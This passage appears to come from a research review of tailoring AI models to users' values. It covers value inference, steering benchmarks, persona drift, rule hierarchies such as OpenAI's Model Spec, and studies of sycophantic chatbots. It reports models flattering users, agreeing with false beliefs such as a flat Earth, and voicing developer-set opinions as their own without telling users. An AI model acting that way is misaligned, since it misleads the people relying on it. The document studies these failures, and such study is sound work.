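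These figures also hold only if there are just two profiles. If a third, balanced profile with equal weights is as likely as the others at the start, then after three choices of A the brief profile has a probability of 77% and the balanced one 21%. A user with balanced preferences would choose between these two answers at random, so they could pick A three times by chance and look like someone who always wants brevity.

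### Do people recognise the values a chatbot infers?

A provider could infer users' values from ordinary conversation instead of asking questions. Yun and colleagues tested this with 20 people aged 20 to 29, recruited through personal and professional contacts. Over about a month, the participants sent an average of 159 messages each to Day, a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day was instructed to act like a curious friend, with no mention of values. Afterwards, an AI system used each person's chats to predict how they had answered the 57-item questionnaire.

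The prediction matched the person's own rating exactly for 30% of the items and came within one point for 64%. If people used all six ratings equally, random guesses on the six-point scale would match about 17% of the time and come within one point about 44%. So the chats contained some information about values, but not enough to rely on for any single one. Agreement was fairly good for humility and achievement, but close to zero for the freedom to develop one's own ideas, the protection of one's public image and the stability of society.

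Participants also compared two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one from the AI, without knowing which was which. Fifteen thought the chart based on their own answers represented them better, and five preferred the AI's. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI systems can understand human values.

Their conviction is weak evidence of accuracy, because the AI's explanations could be persuasive even when it had little to go on. One man rated himself 5 out of 6 on wanting a secure country, but the AI rated him 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the AI's argument was fluent.

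Other mistakes were easier to spot. The AI treated one participant's mention of a cheap but good kebab as partial evidence that he didn't care about wealth. It rated a second participant 2 out of 6 for caring about nature, although he had rated himself 6 and expected his remarks on meditation to count. It also took a third man's habit of asking provocative questions as a sign that he wanted power over people.

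Yun and colleagues recommend showing people the reasons for and against each inference, the messages it was based on, and a measure of uncertainty. That seems sensible. If the user has never talked about a value, a provider could also leave it blank and ask instead of guessing.

### Does conversation change the values it is meant to measure?

Even an accurate reading of a user's values may not stay accurate. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where a partner doesn't want to live. After writing each piece of advice, the participants completed a third of the values questionnaire. They had no AI help with the first and last dilemmas. For the second, 150 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read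 a fixed text that AI models had written.

The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. Compared with the group that read the text, people who talked to a model still reported giving more weight to personal goals relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale. This small to medium effect came mostly from values concerned with achievement and power. All three models produced a similar shift, and how much people liked the model didn't predict how far their values shifted.

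The shift had almost vanished when people answered the questionnaire again after the last dilemma, a task that took about six minutes, so it doesn't show that chatbots make people more selfish. But it could easily mislead a provider that measures values straight after a conversation. All the groups began with an average slightly on the social side of the scale, and after the conversations the three chatbot groups were on the personal side. A system that assigned people to one of two variants according to their side of the scale would have switched the average user in those three groups to the other variant.

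The experiment can't show exactly what caused the shift. People who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the text, and the extra time may have contributed. Whatever the cause, providers matching users to variants would do better to measure values before a conversation than after it, and to combine measurements from several days, as with moods.

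### Do people want an adviser that shares their values?

Matching assumes that people are better off with a model that shares their values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this assumption by separating an adviser's reasons from its decision. In the study, 121 people in the United States and Britain completed a 21-item values questionnaire, then saw eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

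In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For somebody who values kindness above achievement, the three advisers replied as follows:

| Adviser's advice | Adviser's reason | What matches the participant's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows you care | Decision and reason | 31% |
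| Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | Decision only | 29% |
| Stay at home and prepare | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | Reason only | 40% |

Participants most often said they would ask the adviser that argued from their own values but reached the opposite decision, though only modestly more often than the 33% an even split would give. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want alternatives based on what they care about. If so, the user who puts loyalty first might welcome an adviser that told her to report her dishonest colleague now, because he will be in worse trouble if he carries on. A menu that matched her only with advisers that agreed with her decision would leave that adviser out.

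Some participants who seemed to want disagreement may just have picked the advice they agreed with. The study can't exclude this simpler explanation, because the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire and never asked what the person would do. Somebody who values kindness may still think that the presentation should come first this time.

The preference for this adviser also disappeared when Park and colleagues asked which adviser people would use for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. People could now refuse all three advisers, and did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. Refusals to let an adviser draft messages rose from 16% among the third of participants with the weakest value priorities to 41% among the third with the strongest,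 who might seem to have the most to gain from a matched model.

Park and colleagues measured which adviser people picked. They didn't test whether people followed the advice or made better decisions with it, so we still don't know whether a match in values makes advice more useful. A trial could randomly assign people to matched or unmatched advisers and ask them a month later how their decisions turned out.

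### What does a value profile cost in privacy?

A profile good enough to find the right model also describes what matters to a person. In a study by Yun and colleagues, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies using the technology to create value profiles, but 14 had not felt uneasy seeing an AI analyse their own chats. They seem to have objected less to the analysis than to what a company might do with it. When the interviewers asked them to imagine showing a map of their chats to different people, they often wanted an accurate map for themselves but wanted to choose what others saw.

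Yun and colleagues share the fear of manipulation that Gârbacea discusses, and use the term "weaponized empathy" for a chatbot that sounds caring while it steers the user or draws out information. Kirk and colleagues raise a different danger, that a system makes assumptions about people based on a profile and treats them accordingly. A profile built during a stressful month could keep shaping the answers a person gets long after the stress has passed.

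Inference from conversation also exposes people who never agreed to it. One participant had talked to Day about her mother's politics and another about his roommate's habits. Yun and colleagues argue that users should be able to see what a system infers about them and, through them, about other people. They also want clear limits on inference and a way for users to withdraw their consent. Deleting a profile may not be enough if the provider keeps the conversations, because it could infer the profile again.

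Matching a user to a short menu of presets can reveal less about her. With two profiles, the calculation is simple enough to run on a phone. A provider could send everyone the same sample answers with their scores, let the user's device work out which preset fits, and receive only the name of that preset. The provider would still see whatever she then asked the model, but it wouldn't need to keep a profile of her values to help her choose.

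## Does a model keep to the preferences the user chose?

A provider can learn a user's preferences correctly and still give her a model that doesn't follow them. Steerability is how reliably a model's answers shift to match a user's stated preferences without changing in other ways. Suppose a user asks an assistant to put loyalty before honesty, then asks about a colleague who pads his expenses. A tester would check how far the advice moves toward loyalty, if at all, whether the assistant has become less accurate or more flattering, and whether it still puts loyalty first fifty messages later or on an unfamiliar question. Researchers have measured the direction of the change much more thoroughly than how long it lasts.

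### A benchmark with two settings

Sorensen and colleagues describe a kind of test they call a trade-off steerable benchmark. The tester sets the model to each profile in turn, scores its answers by that profile, and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{f \in F} f(M_f).$$

Here $F$ is the set of profiles in the test, $f$ is one profile's way of combining the scores for different qualities, and $M_f$ is the model when set to that profile.

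The fasting question makes a small example. One profile gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and caution 0.2, and the other has the reverse weights:

| Model | Answer at the brief setting | Answer at the cautious setting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the setting | One-line yes (0.80) | Page of risks (0.82) | 1.62 |
| Ignores the setting | Two sentences (0.76) | Two sentences (0.64) | 1.40 |
| Does the opposite | Page of risks (0.28) | One-line yes (0.20) | 0.48 |

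A model can reach a high total while ignoring its setting. For example, a model that always gave an answer scoring 0.9 on both qualities would reach 1.8. Sorensen and colleagues also define a model as steerable if no other setting would serve a user better than her own. A model that ignores its setting meets this definition because every setting serves her equally well. A tester should therefore compare each user's score under her own setting with her score under the other one. With the model that follows its setting, the brief user scores 0.80 under her own setting and 0.28 under the other, while the model that ignores its setting gives her 0.76 under both.

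These benchmarks assume that people can trade one value against another, which many philosophers deny. They also test only the trade-offs their designers thought to include.

### Picking the answer that fits

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces two steerable benchmarks made from answers that people had already rated. The first has moral questions from the forum AskReddit, with ratings of how far each chatbot answer agrees with care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The second uses HelpSteer2, in which people rated pairs of answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The model is given target levels, from 0 to 1, for some or all of these qualities and has to pick the answer closest to them.

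Their method, few-shot comparative regression, gives a language model five similar examples with their scores. The model then scores all the candidate answers on one quality at a time, and a formula picks the answer whose scores are nearest to the target. Suppose the target for the question about the colleague is 1 for loyalty and 0.3 for fairness. If "talk to him first" scores 0.9 and 0.5, its distance from the target is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}$, or about 0.22. If "report him" scores 0.1 and 0.9, its distance is about 1.08, so the system picks "talk to him first".

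Adams and colleagues compared this with describing the target in a prompt and letting the model choose. Guessing would be right about half the time:

| Benchmark | Model | Target in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
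| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Comparative regression did better than prompting every time, but its accuracy on moral questions was still low. Using the larger model hardly improved that accuracy, perhaps because the labels are noisy, with only three crowdworkers rating each answer. Prompting did worse as targets became more detailed, and in the main HelpSteer2 tests it was no better than guessing when the target covered all five qualities.

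Prompted models also tended to pick answers with high levels of every quality, even when the target level for some was low. For example, a user who likes short answers wants low verbosity. Comparative regression reduced this bias because a formula, rather than the model, picks the answer. However, the formula weights every quality equally, and the method only picks among existing answers.

### Writing advice for nineteen values

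In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested whether models can write advice that reflects a person's values. They took the value profiles of 959 US adults who had completed the 57-item values questionnaire and chose 152 that differed as much as possible from one another. Each of the questionnaire's 19 values ranked highest in eight profiles. Schwartz's theory arranges these values in a circle, with compatible ones such as caring and dependability close together and conflicting ones such as caring and dominance far apart.

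Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. In one, someone can take a six-month funded residency to document street vendors, but their older neighbours rely on them to deliver medicine, and their sister has newborn twins and needs help at night.

Few of a person's 19 values matter to any one question, so the system selects two. For each value $v$, it calculates

$$s_v = u_v \times r_v,$$

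where $u_v$ is how much the user cares about the value relative to their own average, and $r_v$ is 1 if the question clearly involves the value, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. A language model assigns $r_v$. Suppose the person with the residency offer scores 1.5 for tradition, 1.2 for achievement, 1.0 for freedom of action and −0.4 for caring. If the dilemma clearly involves all of these except tradition, tradition gets 0 despite being their top value, and the system selects achievement and freedom. The prompt tells the model to favour these two. It also names up to two relevant values that matter less to the user, here caring, as lower priorities.

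Poole and Jahanbakhsh combined this targeted prompt with activation steering or with a separate adapter trained for each value. They compared these methods with three baselines: no personalisation, a prompt with the user's demographics, and a prompt with all 19 values sorted by priority.

Another language model rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each answer expressed each value. The main measure, Spearman's rank correlation, compares the order of those ratings with the user's order, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. With four values, swapping the top two gives 0.8.

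| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 0.34 | – |
| Adapters | 0.38 | 0.25 | – |
| Activation steering and targeted prompt | 0.48 | 0.54 | – |
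| Adapters and targeted prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | – |

A provider that guessed people's values from demographics such as age and politics would have matched them little or no better than one that knew nothing about them.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh credit the targeted prompt's advantage to selecting the relevant values and contrasting them with less important ones. The contrast seems to matter a great deal. When they left out the lower-priority values, the targeted prompt's score on Llama fell from 0.36 to 0.295, about the same as the full profile's 0.292. This suggests that a custom instruction like "put loyalty before honesty" will work better than "I value loyalty".

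The stronger methods produced somewhat less well-reasoned answers. A language model rated how well each answer's reasons supported its recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 5. On Llama, the average fell from 4.0 without personalisation to 3.8 with the targeted prompt and 3.4 with both the prompt and adapters. On Qwen, steering combined with the targeted prompt scored only 2.7, below the 3 defined as adequate. The targeted prompt alone looks like the better choice for Qwen, because it scored 3.5 and matched people's values almost as well as the best method.

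Few messages to chatbots involve such conflicts. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 requests for personal advice, 23 of which involved a clear conflict of values. They consider this a conservative estimate because conflicts can also arise later in a conversation or during other tasks.

### Why were self-enhancement values hardest?

The methods worked least well for self-enhancement values, which concern achievement, status, power and wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models lean toward helping others and being cautious, so steering toward personal ambition has to overcome that default. The residency dilemma fits this explanation. For a user who strongly valued achievement and independence, the model without personalisation recommended staying at home, while every version that used the value profile favoured the residency.

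The detailed results for Qwen support the explanation, but only in part:

| User's top value | No personalisation | Adapters and targeted prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Wealth | −0.05 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Achievement | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Caring | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

People who most valued dominance or wealth gained more than people who most valued caring, but they still ended up with a worse match because they had started further behind. People who most valued achievement gained the least of these four groups. A provider that reported only the average match would hide these differences from the users they affect.

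*Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (Guo, Yao and colleagues) also addresses values that models seldom express. Its method, COUPLE, uses a causal model of how values depend on one another and lead to behaviour. It then works out what an answer should be under different priorities. In the case of the dishonest colleague, ranking loyalty above honesty might change the advice from reporting him to talking to him first, while the facts stay the same.

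Guo and colleagues report that COUPLE outperformed other methods on two datasets with different value systems. COUPLE models the links between values, which could help with a weakness that Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge in their own method, where adding the adjustments for two conflicting values may partly cancel both. The three projects' results can't be ranked because Adams and colleagues count correct picks, while Poole and Jahanbakhsh compare orders of values. Running all three methods on the same dilemmas would show whether modelling the links between values is worth the extra complexity.

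### What else changes when a model gets warmer?

A setting can work as intended and still harm users if it also changes the model's other qualities. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this for warmth, which ChatGPT users can now turn up or down. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

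The original and warm versions answered questions with known answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task, and the warm ones made more errors on all four:

| Task | Questions | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 125 | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 500 | 4.9 |

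The average rise was 7.4 points, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the study's abstract. It reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer. In one illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Three models trained on cold rewrites of the same answers did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process alone didn't cause the problem. The warm answers were shorter, but the rise was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before and, apart from Llama 8B on one test, did about as well on general knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those standard tests could easily miss the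 problem.

One possible cause is that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so warm writing tends to avoid contradiction. A model trained on warm writing may therefore become more agreeable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, but they don't know whether this would keep a model both warm and honest.

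Asking for warmth in a prompt can have a similar effect. When the team put the same instructions in a system prompt for Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o, the losses were smaller and less consistent than after training. But accuracy still fell by up to 14 points on Qwen and 12 on Llama when the user stated a false belief. The study's first version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), tested prompts and cold training only on Qwen and Llama. Adding GPT-4o broadened the evidence, though a replication by another team would strengthen it more.

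These results don't establish that ChatGPT's warmth control reduces accuracy, because the five models date from 2024 and OpenAI may have trained its newer models to be both warm and accurate. Still, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that OpenAI once reversed a change to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. OpenAI could test the control by asking the same factual questions at every level of warmth, with and without the user stating a false belief.

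### Does the change last?

Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a model's gradual departure from an assigned character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. This may happen because the opening instructions make up less and less of the text the model processes. A 100-word instruction is half of a 200-word conversation but only 1% of a 10,000-word one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later studies in which several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations grew, and models eventually went back to their default answers.

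Newer models also drift, some much more than others. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions. Among Anthropic's models alone, drift scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.83, a difference of nearly 30% of the scale. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary, did not reliably reset the drift.

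*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a different pattern for three open models. Their internal activations moved away from the usual assistant character most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding. The two studies may disagree about coding because they measured drift differently and because *ContextEcho* followed some sessions for up to 1,500 steps. The therapy and philosophy results are more worrying for users who have chosen a model's values, because values often matter in those conversations.

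Most of this evidence concerns characters that developers assigned, and a model might drift from a user's chosen values faster or more slowly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored single answers to dilemmas, so they didn't measure drift. A tester could adapt the method in *SPASM* (2026), which is to ask a simulated character the same questions at set points in a conversation and measure how far the answers have moved from the first ones. For the user who puts loyalty first, the tester could ask about the dishonest colleague after 1, 20 and 100 messages, ideally in separate copies of the conversation so that the question doesn't remind the model of the profile.

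Unfamiliar questions also test whether a change holds. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used 132 dilemmas kept out of training, but these were in the same format as the training dilemmas and written by the same language models. Messages from real users would be a harder test, because users often leave out important facts or mention them late.

### Telling three failures apart

Suppose the assistant tells the user who puts loyalty first to report her colleague at once. The profile may be wrong, perhaps because she misread the questionnaire. The model may have ignored a correct profile. Or it may have followed the profile's wording but not its values, for instance by praising her loyalty and then giving the advice it gives everybody. She can't tell these apart from one answer, but a tester can:

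| What went wrong | Test | Result that points to this failure |
|---|---|---|
| The profile was wrong | Let the user correct the profile, then ask again | The advice changes to suit her |
| The model ignored the profile | Ask the same questions with the opposite profile | Neither the reasons nor the recommended actions change |
| The model followed only the wording | Ask with the opposite profile and compare the actions separately from the reasons | The reasons change but the recommended actions don't |

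Each test needs repeated answers to the same questions. If the model recommends reporting the colleague in nine answers out of ten with either profile, the profile has little effect on its advice. If it recommends reporting in two answers out of ten with the profile that puts loyalty first, and in nine out of ten with the one that puts honesty first, it is following the profile. In that case, the user who got the unwelcome advice should check which profile she has.

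The tests also need many dilemmas, because a single unexpected recommendation can still follow from the user's own values, as it did with one of the advisers in Park and colleagues' study. But if a model recommends the same actions to users who value loyalty and users who value honesty across a hundred varied dilemmas, it is probably changing only its wording.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh guarded against this by telling the judge to ignore the names of values and rate only the recommendation and the reasoning, so an answer doesn't score higher for claiming to follow the user's values. But their score can't detect a wrong profile, because they treat the questionnaire as correct. The score also leaves out values that the system classifies as irrelevant to the question, so it can miss a value that matters to the user if the system misclassifies it.

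### Can another language model mark the answers?

A language model can grade factual answers fairly easily when it has the correct ones to compare them with. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o for this and checked its grades against people's on a sample of 470 outputs. Responses about values can't be compared with a correct answer, so the grading model's own leanings affect the grades more.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate how strongly answers expressed particular values. The participants' ratings correlated moderately with the judge's (0.48). On average, they rated the targeted values 4.62 out of 6 in answers written with the targeted prompt and 4.44 in answers without personalisation, an increase that many users might not notice.

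This check covered only the targeted prompt, so the adapters' higher scores for matching values depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The adapters had learned from answers that GPT-4o expanded, and a judge from the same family may detect values expressed that way more readily than people do.

In a separate check of reasoning, 52 people rated answers without personalisation at 4.10 out of 5 and answers from the adapters with the targeted prompt at 3.88. The judge rated them at 3.97 and 3.41, a drop more than twice as large. It may have given lower scores because of the values themselves. With the targeted prompt alone, it rated answers based on personal values at 3.68 and those based on social values at 3.86, although it was instructed not to reward kindness or conventional morality.

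Agreement on individual answers was poor. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge and a person reached 0.21, and two people reached only 0.10. Averages over hundreds of answers can still show which method works better, but a provider shouldn't rely on a single score to decide whether an answer suits a particular user.

Adams and colleagues avoided this problem by using human ratings, but this limited them to testing answers that already existed. For newly written advice, a provider could show each user two answers to the same dilemma, one written for her profile and one for somebody else's, and ask which better reflects her values. If users picked the answer written for them only half the time, the personalisation would be making no difference they could recognise.

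## What should users not be able to choose?

A model that followed every profile faithfully would also serve someone who wanted a racist chatbot or help with an attack. Kirk and colleagues considered this problem in 2023. They accept that a user might want a rude or sarcastic model, but warn that a racist or extremist one could seriously harm other people. They propose three tiers of rules, in which nobody can use a lower tier to undo a rule from a higher one:

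| Tier | Who decides | What the rules cover | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The company that supplies the model | Content that is very likely to be illegal | No terrorist content, no threats of violence |
| Two | That company, or one that builds an app on the model | Whatever the company chooses to forbid or require | Follow a house style, present several views on contested topics |
| Three | The user | Her own wishes, within the other two tiers | A sarcastic tone, short answers |

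The model should mostly refuse requests that break a Tier One rule. If a request breaks a Tier Two rule, the model could respond with a warning, an explanation or an offer of support.

Suppose a user asks for a sarcastic tone, a one-sided case against a tax on the wealthy, and help with hurting a neighbour. Sarcasm is legal, so she can have it unless the app's provider objects, as a bank might in its customer service app.

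Arguing against the tax is also legal, so whether the assistant can do it depends on Tier Two. One company might let the assistant argue only one side, while another might require it to add the case for the tax. Kirk and colleagues would let models express different political views, but only within the limits of liberal democratic values, which rules out fascism. Help with hurting the neighbour falls under Tier One, and no setting can unlock it.

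### The line that nobody has drawn

Kirk and colleagues don't say which principles should decide whether a restriction belongs in Tier One or Tier Two. Content that is already illegal clearly belongs in Tier One. Answers that are legal but harmful, such as encouragement to follow a dangerous diet, are harder to place. They point out that British lawmakers faced the same problem with the Online Safety Bill, whose early versions treated illegal content separately from content that was "legal but harmful".

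Tier One would still vary by country if it relied on the law. Insulting a religion can be a crime in one country and protected speech in another. A company that serves both has to keep separate rules for each or apply the stricter rule to everybody.

The scheme also gives a lot of power to whoever makes the model, because each limit they set applies to every app built on the model. Kirk and colleagues call this both an opportunity and a threat. They assume that companies will act in good faith or that regulators will make them do so.

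The scheme doesn't work for openly released models because it relies on a provider to enforce the upper tiers. Someone who runs a downloaded model on her own computer is the model provider, the app provider and the user, so she can remove restrictions that the developer meant to be permanent. The law still applies to what she does with the answers, and app stores and hosting companies can refuse to carry a service she builds, but none of these can stop her from using the model privately.

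Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training examples are harmless. A provider therefore has to check each variant separately.

### What OpenAI fixes and what it leaves open

OpenAI publishes the behaviour it wants from its models in a document called the Model Spec. The edition that OpenAI (2025) released in October 2025, and has since updated, gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

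| Level | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody during a conversation, including OpenAI |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | OpenAI, or a company building on the model |
| User | Any of these, or the user, by an explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Any of these, and the context can be enough |

OpenAI calls this ordering the chain of command. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Users can't override root and system rules, but most of the rest are defaults they can change. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The defaults on truthfulness and balance are at the user level, so users have to ask explicitly to change them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that requiring an explicit request keeps a change in factual stance visible.

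The sarcastic tone is an easy case. In one of OpenAI's examples, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and the model should joke about his height and hairline because the rule against abuse is a default that he can lift. But if a pupil wants new taunts for a gay schoolmate, the model should refuse, because the rule against hateful content about protected groups is at the root level, which users can't override.

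If a user asks whether the wealthy should pay more tax, the model should give arguments on both sides, such as that the tax would fund public services and that it might drive investors away. If she asks for an argument against the tax, the model should write one. A company building on the model can also give it a permanent opinion. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model then presents that view to users as its own. OpenAI concedes that users may not know about the instruction.

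OpenAI holds its own consumer products to a stricter standard. It has promised that customisation in ChatGPT won't override any principle above the guideline level, which includes balance. This seems to rule out a conservative or socialist preset, even though users can ask ChatGPT for a partisan argument and another company can sell a partisan chatbot built on the same model. It would also explain why ChatGPT's presets adjust its manner, even though OpenAI promised in 2023 to let users define the assistant's values.

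OpenAI also limits personalised political persuasion. In its example, a 41-year-old father of two who plans to vote for one candidate asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer general arguments for the rival and information relevant to his interests, but not a case tailored to persuade him. Otherwise, as OpenAI notes, anyone could get such a case by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. This restriction matters more for personalised assistants, because a stored value profile would make the tailoring much easier.

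Help with violence is prohibited at the root level, but the rule depends on the purpose of a request rather than its topic. If a user says she is building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume, the model should refuse. If she asks for the volume of such a bomb without suggesting that she will build one, the model should give the answer, about 4.19 cubic metres. It should decide without asking about her intentions.

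A user who hides her purpose can therefore get the number. That hardly matters for school geometry, and OpenAI has a separate rule against giving out dangerous information. A stricter rule that blocked every mention of bombs would also block help with history homework.

### Do the models obey?

A published limit protects people only if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used language models to judge the responses. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the rules 79% of the time on average. It did worse on avoiding political manipulation and on advice in regulated areas such as medicine. OpenAI's models did better at presenting varied political opinions.

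These results are from 2025, and later models may do better. In March 2026 OpenAI released its own tests and reported broad improvement over time, though it attributed a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules. It also said its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### Anthropic relies more on judgment

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. Like OpenAI, Anthropic generally gives its own rules priority over instructions from companies that build on its model, and those companies' instructions priority over users' requests. The constitution lists seven hard constraints that no instruction can lift, including bans on helping with weapons that could cause mass casualties and on producing sexual material involving children. Anthropic asks Claude to handle most other cases by weighing benefits and harms in context.

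OpenAI has argued against leaving so much to a model's judgment. It wrote in March 2026 that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic replies that rules can fail in situations their authors didn't foresee, and that judgment adapts better.

The two companies treat the first two requests in much the same way:

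| Request | Kirk and colleagues' tiers | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sarcastic tone | The user decides, unless a provider objects | The user can ask for it | The user can ask for it, including harsh feedback |
| A one-sided case against a tax | Depends on the provider's rules | Balance is the default, but the user can ask for one side | Balance is the default, but Claude should be willing to argue for views it doesn't hold |
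| Help with violence | Refusal fixed by the model provider | Refusal at the root level | An absolute ban for mass-casualty weapons, judgment for other violence |

They differ most on violence that falls outside Anthropic's hard constraints. Claude should still refuse to help hurt the neighbour, because clear ill intent is a reason to withhold help, but it decides this by weighing the case instead of applying an absolute rule. Fixed rules are easier for users to predict and for auditors to test. Judgment could better handle an unusual case, such as a novelist's question about a murder, but two variants might judge the same case differently. For a menu with many variants, fixed rules seem safer for the most serious harms.

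### Would people choose a flatterer?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

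Critics of user choice can argue that people who like flattery may pick a model that flatters them, and that a provider competing for their approval will supply one.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. A user who discusses her dishonest colleague with such a model could therefore become surer of whatever she already believed and keep returning to the model.

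OpenAI gave that version of GPT-4o to everyone who used the default, including people who wanted frank advice. Nobody chose it from a menu, so the case doesn't show that a menu would make things worse. In response, OpenAI promised, among other things, to let users choose among several personalities.

The thumbs-up ratings were also a different kind of choice, because they record whether somebody liked an answer just after reading it. A user who sets up her assistant in advance might ask for honest criticism, then give it a thumbs-down when she gets it. If the provider trains on her ratings, it will gradually undo her setting. The provider could respect her considered choice by leaving the ratings out of training for that setting, or by asking her about an answer again a week later.

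OpenAI now tells its models not to be sycophantic. Under this rule, the facts in an answer shouldn't change because the user has stated an opinion, and criticism should be constructive. But the rule is only a default, so a user could override it by explicitly asking for flattery, which seems harmless for a birthday poem but less so for a business plan. Warmer models can also make more factual errors, so a provider should check the accuracy of every friendly variant instead of relying on the rule.

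### Would partisan chatbots divide people further?

Kirk and colleagues worry that people who use models that share their politics will see less of other people's views, and that this will divide society and spread misinformation. They base this concern on research about social media and search engines. Several teams have since run experiments with chatbots.

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared ordinary web search with search through a chatbot. People who used the chatbot asked more questions that favoured what they already believed. A chatbot that shared their opinion made this tendency stronger.

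*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the worry most directly. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political topics such as gun control with chatbots that agreed with them or challenged them. A short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased.

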